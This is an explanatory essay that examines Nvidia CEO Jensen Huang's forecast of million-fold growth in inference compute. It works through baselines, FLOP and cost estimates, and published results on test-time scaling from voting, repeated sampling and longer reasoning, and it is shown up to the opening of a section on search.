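# Could Future Reasoning Models Need Millions of Times More Inference Compute?

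## What was claimed, and a million times more than what?

Inference compute is the computation used to run an AI model after it has been trained. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and then runs it each time someone gives it a question or task. Early chatbots used little computation per run. Developers then found that a model often does better when it spends more computation on the same task, which researchers call test-time scaling, and the largest runs have been growing since. In February 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a much-repeated forecast that future models could need hundreds of thousands or even millions of times more compute.

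A language model works in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. It reads the tokens of the question, then writes its reply one token at a time, and each token takes a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic. This arithmetic is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single operations on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. A one-shot answer is a reply the model writes directly. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps first, sometimes many thousands of tokens of them. An agent works over many steps, running code or opening web pages and reading the results before it continues, alone or alongside other agents. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that agents take in longer inputs than chatbots, use more computing power to process them and produce longer outputs.

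### The earnings call

Huang made the forecast on 26 February 2025, on Nvidia's quarterly results call with financial analysts. A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken chip stocks with R1, a cheap reasoning model. According to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia nukes AI noise with more hype backed by big numbers*, DeepSeek put the training cost as low as $6.5 million, a figure that many people came to doubt, and used chips that Nvidia had modified for sale in China. If a good model needed so little hardware, Nvidia's sales looked less secure.

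Huang replied that computing would move to inference, and he gave three increasing figures. He said chains of reasoning and search already took 100 times more inference compute than the one-shot answers of early language models, and the next generation could take thousands of times more. Beyond that, he hoped for "extremely thoughtful and simulation-based and search-based models" that could need "hundreds of thousands, millions of times more compute than today". Search means generating many candidate steps or solutions and using scores to choose which to pursue. Simulation means following a modelled course of events to its outcome. Huang defined neither word, gave no date and named no task for the top figure, and he hedged it with "could" and "hopefully". Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, was more exact about the lowest figure, describing it as "100x more compute per task".

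Nvidia had a financial interest in this answer. It took in $39.3 billion that quarter, $35.6 billion of it from the data-centre business, which sells the chips in question. In Computer Weekly's *Nvidia CEO claims reasoning models will boost GPU demand*, Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called the emphasis on reasoning models "a good verbal counter" to the worries about DeepSeek. That seems a fair account of the argument's purpose. Nvidia's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the numbers, and outsiders can check many of them. R1 even supports Huang's case a little, since it was cheap to train but generated far more tokens per answer than earlier one-shot models.

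The hundredfold step compares reasoning models with one-shot answers, but the top step compares future models with "today". If today's model is a reasoning model that already uses 100 times the compute of a one-shot answer, then a million times today's compute is 100 million times that of a one-shot answer. Huang was speaking off the cuff and probably didn't intend the distinction, but the choice of baseline changes the estimate by a factor of 100.

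### The number keeps changing

Huang used the hundredfold figure again in March 2025, in a speech transcribed in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2025). This time he compared it with what "we thought we needed this time last year", so the baseline was now an old forecast. He reached the figure in two ways. A reasoning model might write 100 times more tokens, or it might write ten times more tokens and have to compute ten times faster so that the user doesn't lose patience, which also multiplies to 100.

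The ten-times-ten version counts the same increase twice. Generating ten times more tokens takes ten times more operations, so finishing in the same time requires hardware that performs ten times more operations per second. This is the same tenfold increase, expressed as a rate. Huang also said that the newer models were more complex, and ten times more arithmetic per token would supply the second factor of ten, but he didn't say how much more complex they were.

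In September 2025, on a podcast that The Singju Post transcribed, Huang said that inference was "about to go up by a billion times". When the host said a million, Huang corrected him to a billion. Neither mentioned a baseline.

The claim most easily confused with the 2025 forecast came at Nvidia's conference in March 2026. According to the company's transcript (NVIDIA, 2026), Huang traced the progression from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and then to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He said that over the previous two years the compute required for the work had increased about 10,000-fold and usage about 100-fold, so demand had increased a million-fold. He called this "the feeling that we all have", which suggests that nobody had measured it.

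Two months later, in a conversation recorded in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), Huang put the compute for agents at "like 1,000x more" than for generative AI and again multiplied by 100 for the growth in users. That makes an increase of 100,000 times, a tenth of the March figure, for about the same two years. I wouldn't read much into the change on its own, because these are round numbers that an executive gave on stage.

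By Huang's own account, though, compute per piece of work had risen 1,000 to 10,000 times by spring 2026, so reaching a million times would take a further 100- to 1,000-fold increase.

### Three quantities under one word

The March 2026 figure does not confirm the February 2025 forecast, although both give a factor of a million. The forecast was about future compute per task, whereas the March 2026 figure covers past growth in total compute across all users, including a hundredfold growth in usage.

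It helps to distinguish three quantities. The *largest task* is the most compute anyone spends on a single piece of work. The *typical task* is the compute an ordinary request uses. *Total demand* is the number of tasks multiplied by the average compute per task. Suppose one request in a million takes a million times the usual compute, and the rest stay the same. The largest task then grows a millionfold, the typical task doesn't grow, and total demand doubles. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) cites a figure of 1 billion ChatGPT messages a day, so one in a million would mean a thousand such requests a day.

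Huang never said whether he meant the largest task or the typical one. The difference matters a great deal to Nvidia's shareholders, because chip sales follow total demand, which a handful of enormous runs would barely affect. A scientist with one hard problem may care only about the largest task. The largest-task interpretation is also the one with recorded cases to test it against, including a September 2026 run on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, for which OpenAI reports about 130 billion output tokens.

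### How much the baseline matters

Even for a single task, the multiplier depends heavily on the baseline answer. In a demonstration during Huang's 2025 keynote, two models had to seat guests around a wedding table while respecting traditions, camera angles and family feuds. The older model gave a wrong one-shot answer of 439 tokens, while R1 used about 8,600 tokens, 20 times as many, and got it right. Nvidia chose this problem to show reasoning at its best.

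The ratio is lower in other comparisons. In an informal test of just five ordinary questions from an employee's chat history, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 wrote about two and a half times as many tokens as the non-reasoning GPT-4o. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports a larger comparison using simple multiple-choice questions, in which standard models used 37.7 tokens on average and reasoning models used 543.5 more.

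| Comparison | One-shot tokens | Reasoning tokens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat questions (Epoch AI) | 540 | 1,392 | 2.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions (Science News) | 37.7 | 581.2 | 15 |
| Wedding seating (Rev) | 439 | about 8,600 | 20 |

The multiplier in the multiple-choice row is large because a model needs very few tokens to name the right option without reasoning first. The reasoning answers in that row are barely longer than the one-shot answers to everyday questions.

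"A million times more compute" could mean very different amounts, depending on the starting point. A million times a 37.7-token answer is about 38 million tokens, and a million times a 500-token answer is 500 million. If the starting point is a reasoning answer that already takes 100 times as much as the 500-token answer, the total is 50 billion tokens, which is over 1,000 times the smallest of the three.

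### A fixed starting point

A useful multiplier therefore needs a baseline in FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for a chatbot reply supplies one. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To produce a token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses, one multiplication and one addition. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which means that only some of their parameters are active for any given token, and only the active ones count towards the arithmetic. With 100 billion active parameters:

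- one token takes 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^11 FLOP;
- a 500-token answer takes 500 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^14 FLOP, or 100 trillion operations;
- a million such answers take 10^20 FLOP.

Epoch AI chose high values for both inputs. It had GPT-4o in mind, whose size OpenAI has not published, and it cites a dataset of chatbot conversations in which the average reply was under 270 tokens. The true figure for a 2025 chatbot could easily be a few times lower. But in July 2026 Ostrovsky still gave the same order of magnitude, "100 trillion-odd calculations" for a response.

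The wedding demonstration used roughly six times as much compute as this baseline, far less than a hundred times. Huang stressed that R1 had 680 billion parameters, but Epoch AI notes that only 37 billion are active at a time, so the 8,600 tokens took about 6 × 10^14 FLOP.

A single H100, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses for its estimate, would take about 12 days to perform 10^20 FLOP of inference. The chip's peak rate is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but Epoch AI estimates that inference usually runs at around 10% of peak, which gives about 280 hours. At a sustained 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a little under a third of peak, the chip would take about 93 hours. That rate is typical of training but optimistic for inference.

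The rate is low because of the time spent reading from memory. As Huang explained in the 2025 keynote, a chip can take in a long input quickly because it processes many tokens together, and its speed is limited by arithmetic. But to generate each new token, the system has to read the model's parameters from memory again, and the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. Operators reduce this waiting by serving many users in one batch, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for every user, but they don't eliminate it.

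### Four days of chip time, or $20,000

Renting the hardware for such a job is cheap. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 at $2.82 an hour, so 93 hours cost about $260 and 280 hours about $790. Rental prices change, though. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

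Buying the same number of tokens from a leading developer costs far more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's price as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a 500-token answer costs two cents and 500 million tokens cost $20,000. That is 25 times the higher rental estimate and more than 75 times the lower one.

Model size may explain part of the gap. Anthropic doesn't publish how many parameters Fable 5.2 has, but a model with several hundred billion active parameters would need several times 10^20 FLOP for those tokens. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is easier to compare because its size is public. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reported at the model's release that it has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion. Generating the same 500 million tokens with V4-Pro takes about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which at 10% of peak is some 140 hours on an H100, or $390 in rent. DeepSeek's *Models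 & Pricing* lists $1.98 per million output tokens off-peak, so the tokens would sell for $990, about two and a half times the estimated rent.

Computation alone can't explain all of the rest of Fable's premium. A developer's price also has to cover training, research, staff, chips that sit idle between peaks in demand, and profit. Huang told the Milken Institute's audience that gross margins at OpenAI and Anthropic had turned strongly positive. Some price differences are unrelated to the amount of computation. DeepSeek charges double at peak hours for identical tokens, and Anthropic charges double for a fast mode that delivers the same model's output up to 2.5 times sooner. Dollar prices are therefore a poor proxy for FLOP, and comparisons across several years are even less reliable because the price of a given level of ability has been falling.

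### Building a million out of smaller numbers

No single change has to supply the whole factor. Ignoring input for the moment, the compute multiplier for a task is roughly a product:

multiplier = model size × length of reasoning × attempts × agents × rounds of work

Model size here means active parameters relative to the baseline's 100 billion, and length means tokens per attempt relative to 500. The other three are plain counts. One combination that reaches a million looks like this:

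| Factor | Baseline | Example | Multiplies compute by | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 200 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 500 | 25,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Attempts per agent in each round | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Agents | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Rounds of work | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

None of these entries is unusual by the standards of late 2026. The length is about three times what R1 wrote for the wedding table. Anthropic says that in its own tests, Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand. The whole task takes 250 million tokens at 4 × 10^11 FLOP each, or 10^20 FLOP in total.

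The wait also depends on how the factors combine. Attempts and agents can run in parallel, but tokens within an attempt, and rounds that build on earlier rounds, have to run one after another. In the example, the longest such sequence is ten rounds of 25,000 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, a rate that Huang quoted in 2025 for a single user on Nvidia's older Hopper chips, it takes about 42 minutes, given enough chips to run all thousand attempts in each round in parallel. If the millionfold increase instead went into one unbroken chain of reasoning, 500 million tokens long on the baseline model, the chain would take 58 days at the same rate.

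The product is easy to inflate by counting the same work twice. An agent that starts again after a failed test has made another attempt and perhaps begun another round, but counting the restart as both makes the total too high. The calculation also needs the average output per agent, since a few of the hundred agents may do most of the writing. The multiplier measures only the compute used, so it is the same for a hundred agents that repeat one another's mistakes as for a hundred that don't.

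### What a token count leaves out

Developers usually report output tokens, if they report anything, but these can leave out a large part of the compute. Each input token takes about two operations per active parameter, the same as an output token. So an input of 100,000 tokens, around 200 pages, adds about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, 200 times the baseline, even if the reply is a single paragraph. Epoch AI estimates that such a request uses almost 40 watt-hours, compared with 0.3 for a short question. A long attachment can therefore multiply compute a hundredfold without any extra reasoning.

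Long inputs require additional compute. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others. In its basic form, the work it takes grows with the square of the input's length, so ten times more text means a hundred times more of that work. Epoch AI's energy figures assume this basic form, though it notes that developers with very long input windows have almost certainly found something better. The system can also keep intermediate results in a cache, so it doesn't have to repeat all the work with every message. Anthropic's prices reflect the saving, at $8 per million tokens for fresh input to Fable 5.2 and $0.20 per million for input read from the cache. For an agent that returns to the same large body of code hundreds of times, the compute depends heavily on how often the cache still holds what it needs.

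Token counts also omit most of the work done outside the model. An agent may compile a program, run a test suite or start a physics simulation, but the token count includes only the command it wrote and whatever part of the result it read back. A fifty-token command can start a job that runs on a supercomputer for a week. The omission is small when a language model searches by checking its own text, but a token count could miss nearly all of the compute used by the simulation-based models in Huang's forecast.

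## What does each further tenfold increase in compute buy?

Huang's forecast assumes that spending more compute on a task keeps improving the result. Published measurements support a weaker claim. On many tests, accuracy rises by a roughly constant number of percentage points each time compute increases tenfold, until it levels off. If C is the compute in multiples of some baseline, the rising part of the curve is roughly

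accuracy ≈ a + b × log10(C)

where a is the accuracy at the baseline and b is the gain from each tenfold step. A millionfold increase is six of these steps, so if each one adds 5 points, all six add 30. The steps get more expensive, though. Starting from a 500-token answer, the first step adds 4,500 tokens and the sixth adds 450 million, for the same 5 points.

### Longer reasoning, votes and verifiers

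The best-known curve of this kind is in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1. It plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rises smoothly as o1 works longer on each problem.

That chart is about longer reasoning within one attempt. OpenAI also had o1 attempt each problem many times. A single attempt was right 74% of the time, against 12% for GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised the score to 83%. Using a trained scoring model to choose the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

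These methods fail in different ways. With longer reasoning, the model can build on its earlier steps and correct them, but it has to recover from a bad start on its own. Voting works without a judge, but a program must be able to compare the final answers. A verifier, meaning anything that judges a candidate answer, can pick out a correct solution even if only one attempt in a thousand reached it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that results become hard to compare when researchers treat such methods as interchangeable uses of one "budget". They also distinguish these methods from tree search, which scores unfinished answers and drops the weak ones.

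Even for o1, the gain from voting depended heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a vote among 64 attempts used 64 times the compute but raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions in that set, voting lowered the score slightly.

Outside verification helped far more at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest where OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points using OpenAI's method for selecting among its candidate answers. It would have averaged 156 if the 50 had been picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, relying on the contest's grading to verify its answers.

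The ranking of the methods also depends on whether one counts tokens or time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with voting on a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens, but voting could reach it 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel.

### When a million attempts help

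For repeated attempts with a perfect verifier, the curve follows from a short calculation. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a chance p of being right. It fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Over a whole test, coverage is the share of problems that at least one of the k attempts solves.

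| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 29 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | about 3,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% | about 3 million |

The problem in the top row needs only 29 attempts for a 95% chance of a correct answer, and the one in the middle row needs 3,000, so a million would be a waste on either. If the verifier stops the run at the first correct answer, these problems take only 10 and 1,000 attempts on average, and the rest of the budget goes unused. A budget of a million matters only when p is somewhere near one in a million. At one in a billion, a million attempts have a 0.1% chance of producing a correct answer, and if the model can't produce the solution at all, they never succeed.

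Nobody knows p for a problem that no attempt has yet solved. A run of 10,000 failures is consistent with a p as high as about 0.0003 (at 95% confidence), in which case another 10,000 attempts would probably work. It is also consistent with a p of zero, in which case further attempts are useless.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage over four tenfold increases in the number of attempts, from 1 to 10,000. Open models worked on mathematics and programming problems, making each attempt without knowledge of the others.

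Coverage grew across the whole range of attempts for almost every model. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of high-school competition math problems. But none of the Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that those models were trained on too little code.

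On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Test suites checked the fixes, so coverage was close to a usable success rate, though some tests were unreliable.

The curves are much flatter than the formula for a single problem would suggest. With Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.44% after 10,000. The unsolved share fell about 11-fold, from 17.1% to 1.56%, for 100 times the compute. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have fallen to 0.171 to the power of 100, which is about 10^-77.

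The difference comes from averaging over problems of mixed difficulty. If a test has equal numbers of problems that a single attempt solves with probability 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, ten attempts solve most of the easiest group, a hundred solve most of the next, and each further tenfold increase adds roughly one more group. The average success rate rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, although the success rate on any individual problem does not.

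*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) models the mixture with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. When k is large, the unsolved share then shrinks as a power law, in proportion to k^-α. The exponent α is small when the test contains many problems with p close to zero. If α is 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unsolved share, and a million attempts reduce it by a factor of about 63.

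Brown and colleagues fitted a related power law to the logarithm of coverage. It describes most of their curves well but misses some, notably for formal proofs. The fit summarizes how hard the problems in a particular test are, so there is no strong reason to expect the same exponent on another test, or a hundred times beyond the last measurement.

### Why votes stop helping

With voting, by contrast, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer as the number of attempts grows. The vote therefore converges on the model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong.

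Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the wrong answer leads by about 100 votes, nearly four times the typical random variation in that lead, so the vote is almost certain to be wrong. If the model's errors are instead spread over many answers, none of them above 10%, the vote is almost certain to be right. In both cases, another million attempts would be very unlikely to change the outcome.

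This matches what Brown and colleagues saw on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose by more than 15 points. When voting or a trained scoring model chose the answer, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model was solving more problems, but these methods mostly failed to pick out the additional correct solutions.

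Hariri and colleagues found the same gap in newer reasoning models, and released 1,403,520 sampled attempts so that others could test selection methods without generating the answers again. In one part of the study, 20 model configurations each attempted 120 competition problems 80 times. Median coverage rose from 56.5% with one attempt to 82.1% with 80. Median reliability, the share of problems answered correctly in all 80 attempts, was only 15%.

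The best configuration on a single attempt, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, scored 75.6%. After 80 attempts its coverage was 91.7%, but a vote reached only 78.3%. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability per token made accuracy fall to 65.8% as the number of attempts grew. A larger pool contained more right answers, but also more wrong ones that scored well on this measure.

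On a separate set of 3,600 graduate-level questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, set to high effort, made 80 attempts at each question and got 650 of them wrong every time. The questions are multiple choice, mostly with about ten options, so random guessing would almost always pick the right option at least once in 80 tries. Unless many of its replies were unreadable, the model must have been choosing the same few wrong options repeatedly, and adding more votes would not correct those errors.

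### Trading model size for attempts

Extra inference compute can also substitute for a larger model, which complicates any forecast based only on the number of attempts. Snell, Lee and colleagues studied this tradeoff in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), using 500 MATH problems and a version of Google's PaLM 2. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them, then looked for the best way to use a given amount of inference compute at each level.

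On easy problems, the model did best by revising one answer repeatedly. On harder ones, it did better with a mix of revisions and fresh attempts, presumably because a fresh attempt can take a different approach. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the results of 256 plain attempts with as few as 64. This fourfold reduction excludes the samples used to estimate difficulty, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge. They took 2,048 per problem, eight times as many as the 256 plain attempts.

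They then compared the small model, using extra inference, with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. To make this fair, they gave both the same total compute, including training. A 14-fold larger model costs 14 times as much to train and 14 times as much per token, so the small model could spend the training savings on inference. If M is the size ratio and R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its life divided by the number it was trained on, the small model can use

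M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal inference compute. With M = 14, that is about 258 times when R is 0.16, but only 16 times when R is 22. A heavily used model has a high R, because there are so many answers to spread the training savings over.

The small model with extra inference often won on easy and medium problems, especially when R was low. On the hardest problems it gained very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute. This is evidence against the idea that the hardest tasks will use the most inference, at least with 2024 methods. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a follow-up with newer models, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. The best strategy again depended on the model, the scoring model and the difficulty.

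Brown and colleagues had found a similar saving in dollars. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39.

Roberts and colleagues ask how a developer should train a model that will make many attempts. The usual rule, called Chinchilla scaling after a 2022 model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This gives the best model for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the compute needed to run it. Roberts and colleagues fixed both the training and inference budgets. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations for N parameters and D tokens, and k attempts take about 2 × N × k operations per token, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute.

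They fitted their model to 106 small language models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then checked the prediction on models they had trained for much longer than usual. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best conventionally trained model had 455 million parameters and could make about two attempts within the compute budget. A 37-million-parameter model, trained with the same amount of compute on around 3,000 tokens per parameter, could make 27. Coverage was 27.3% for the larger model and 49.9% for the smaller one.

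The long-trained small models did better on all eight tests, and still did better after further training on the three tests where Roberts and colleagues tried it. But the models were tiny and the tasks simple, and coverage assumes that something can recognise the right answer. Even so, the LAMBADA comparison shows that the number of attempts is a poor measure of compute, because attempts rose more than tenfold while inference compute stayed the same.

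### How much longer can a model usefully reason?

Longer reasoning has no formula as simple as the one for coverage, and published experiments cover a narrower range of compute. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME problems, with 32 reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model started to finish before using its budget, they added "Wait" to keep it reasoning, and when it reached the budget, they forced it to answer.

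The stronger model, a version of DeepSeek's R1, scored 28.2% at 500 tokens, 37.8% at 2,000, 46.5% at 4,000 and 53.8% at 8,000. It peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and dropped to 54.9% at 16,000. Zhou and colleagues report that the gain from each extra 500 tokens fell from 3.2 points at the start to −0.3 at the end.

Most of that decline is expected on a logarithmic curve, because an extra 500 tokens doubles the smallest budget but adds only 3% to the largest. Each of the first two doublings added about 5 points, and the next two added 8.7 and 7.3 points. The last doubling, from about 8,000 tokens, added only 1.1 points.

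Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that extra reasoning makes the models worse, an effect they call overthinking. In one example, the model had correctly answered 220 to a counting problem at 4,000 tokens, but then it double-checked and had changed its answer to 198 by 8,000 tokens. They examined 80 cases in which the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and judged that in about two-thirds it had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer.

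Overthinking does happen, but the evidence that it causes a net loss on AIME is weak. The fall of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60. Over eight steps of 500 tokens, it also averages about −0.1 points per step, not the reported −0.3. The counts of changed answers are more seriously inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues list 61 changes from right to wrong between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens but 79 between 12,000 and 16,000, and the longer range can't have fewer changes than the shorter one it includes. Their result on GPQA Diamond is somewhat better evidence, since accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five questions out of 198.

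They also found that long answers were less accurate when the length wasn't forced, but that could be because models write more when a problem is hard. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 open models on five tests and found that 97% of the configurations used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. Across the models, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute and then flattened. On the easier mathematics tests, it flattened below 10^16 FLOP per question, which is 100 times the 500-token baseline. On harder tests, it flattened at higher compute. These curves combine results from different models, so the rise partly reflects better training as well as longer answers.

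Returns also collapse at different points for different models and problems. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest MATH problems to 7,500 for the hardest. Hariri and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of effort on 186 recent competition problems. With 80 attempts and a trained model choosing among them, it scored 58.1% at low effort, 75.8% at medium and 81.7% at high. At high effort, 16% of the replies reached the cap of 81,920 tokens. Since gpt-oss-20b can still gain at such lengths, it doesn't share R1-32B's limit of about 12,000 tokens, and developers can presumably raise the limit further with training.

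### What 172 times more compute bought on ARC-AGI

The most expensive of these comparisons dates from two months before Huang's forecast and uses ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the original version, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one grid into another, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for people, but GPT-4o had scored only 5%.

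In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two compute settings (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score on 100 private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

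The higher setting used about 172 times the compute and scored 11.8 points higher, or 5.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute. It took only about 11 times as long, so much of the extra work must have run in parallel. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a task.

57 million tokens is 114,000 times the length of a 500-token answer. The total came from 1,024 samples averaging about 56,000 tokens each, so even a single sample was typically more than 100 times the baseline. A multiplier in the hundreds of thousands was therefore close by the end of 2024, at least in tokens and on a benchmark where OpenAI had a strong incentive to do well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* says the o3 preview applied close to the maximum resources to the test.

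Compute explains only part of the improvement over GPT-4o. OpenAI also trained o3 differently, including on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Even at the higher compute setting, o3 failed about 9% of a separate public set of tasks. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview.

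Scores on harder versions of the test have since risen a long way. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize put the best commercial model at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, for $2.20 a task, and the best competition entry at 24%, for $0.20. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition entry has now reached 91.25%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. Every frontier model scored below 1% at launch, according to R&D World. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one.

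These jumps between models are far larger than anything o3 gained from 172 times more compute, and they don't look like the product of brute force. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which analyzes an earlier version of Astra, reports that once a frontier model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that a model might need many more actions than a person to solve a game. Within a single model, scores still typically level off as thinking time increases, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

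### From "more helps" to "a million times more"

Converting the main results to points per tenfold step makes them easier to compare.

| Method and test | Source | Range | Score | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning, AIME | Zhou and colleagues | 500 to 8,000 tokens | 28.2% to 53.8% | 21 |
| The same, continued | Zhou and colleagues | 8,000 to 16,000 tokens | 53.8% to 54.9% | 4 |
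| Vote, AIME | OpenAI | 1 to 64 attempts | 74.4% to 83.3% | 5 |
| Vote, competition maths | Hariri and colleagues | 1 to 80 attempts | 75.6% to 78.3% | 1.5 |
| Coverage, same attempts | Hariri and colleagues | 1 to 80 attempts | 75.6% to 91.7% | 8 |
| Trained ranking, AIME | OpenAI | 1 to 1,000 attempts | 74.4% to 93% | 6 |
| More samples, ARC-AGI-1 | ARC Prize | 6 to 1,024 samples | 75.7% to 87.5% | 5 |
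| Vote or trained ranking, MATH | Brown and colleagues | 100 to 10,000 attempts | 40.5% to 41.4% | 0.5 |
| Coverage, MATH | Brown and colleagues | 100 to 10,000 attempts | 82.9% to 98.4% | 8 |

A gain of 5 points per tenfold increase in compute can't continue for long on the same test. o3 scored 87.5%, so even if its gains had continued at the same rate, it would have reached 100% after another 230-fold increase. Using more compute than that makes sense only on harder problems, where scores start lower and may not improve because the model has no real chance of success.

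The last tenfold increase also has to be worth its price to someone. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens, expanding a 500-token answer tenfold costs an extra 18 cents, while the sixth tenfold step costs an extra $18,000. If each step raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the first is worth buying for anyone who values a correct answer at more than $3.60, and the sixth only for someone who values it at more than $360,000. Some problems are worth that much, for example in drug or chip design, but they are a tiny share of what people ask a chatbot. The buyer could also wait for a better model, which would have been the better choice on ARC-AGI.

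So even though more compute helps, people may never use a million times more of it. They might do so for a problem that is valuable enough, that the model has a small but real chance of solving, and whose solution they can recognise.

A forecast for a millionfold increase extrapolates further for some methods than for others. Zhou and colleagues varied reasoning length by a factor of 32, so a single chain a million times longer than their shortest would be about 30,000 times longer than their longest. Brown and colleagues tested up to 10,000 attempts, so a million would be 100 times more than they measured. For programming problems with test cases, measurements already extend to a million samples per problem. Brown and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a competitive programming system from DeepMind, whose results were still improving at that number.

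These distances all start from a single short answer or a single attempt. Huang's starting point was "today". If that means one o3 attempt of 56,000 tokens, a million times more is 56 billion tokens, about 1,000 times what o3 used per task at its higher setting.

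## What would search-based reasoning demand?

The methods covered so far use extra compute on whole answers, either by making one answer longer or by producing many. Search also scores unfinished answers, so it can drop a bad start before generating the rest. The compute it needs depends on how many unfinished answers it has to examine, and that number can grow very quickly.

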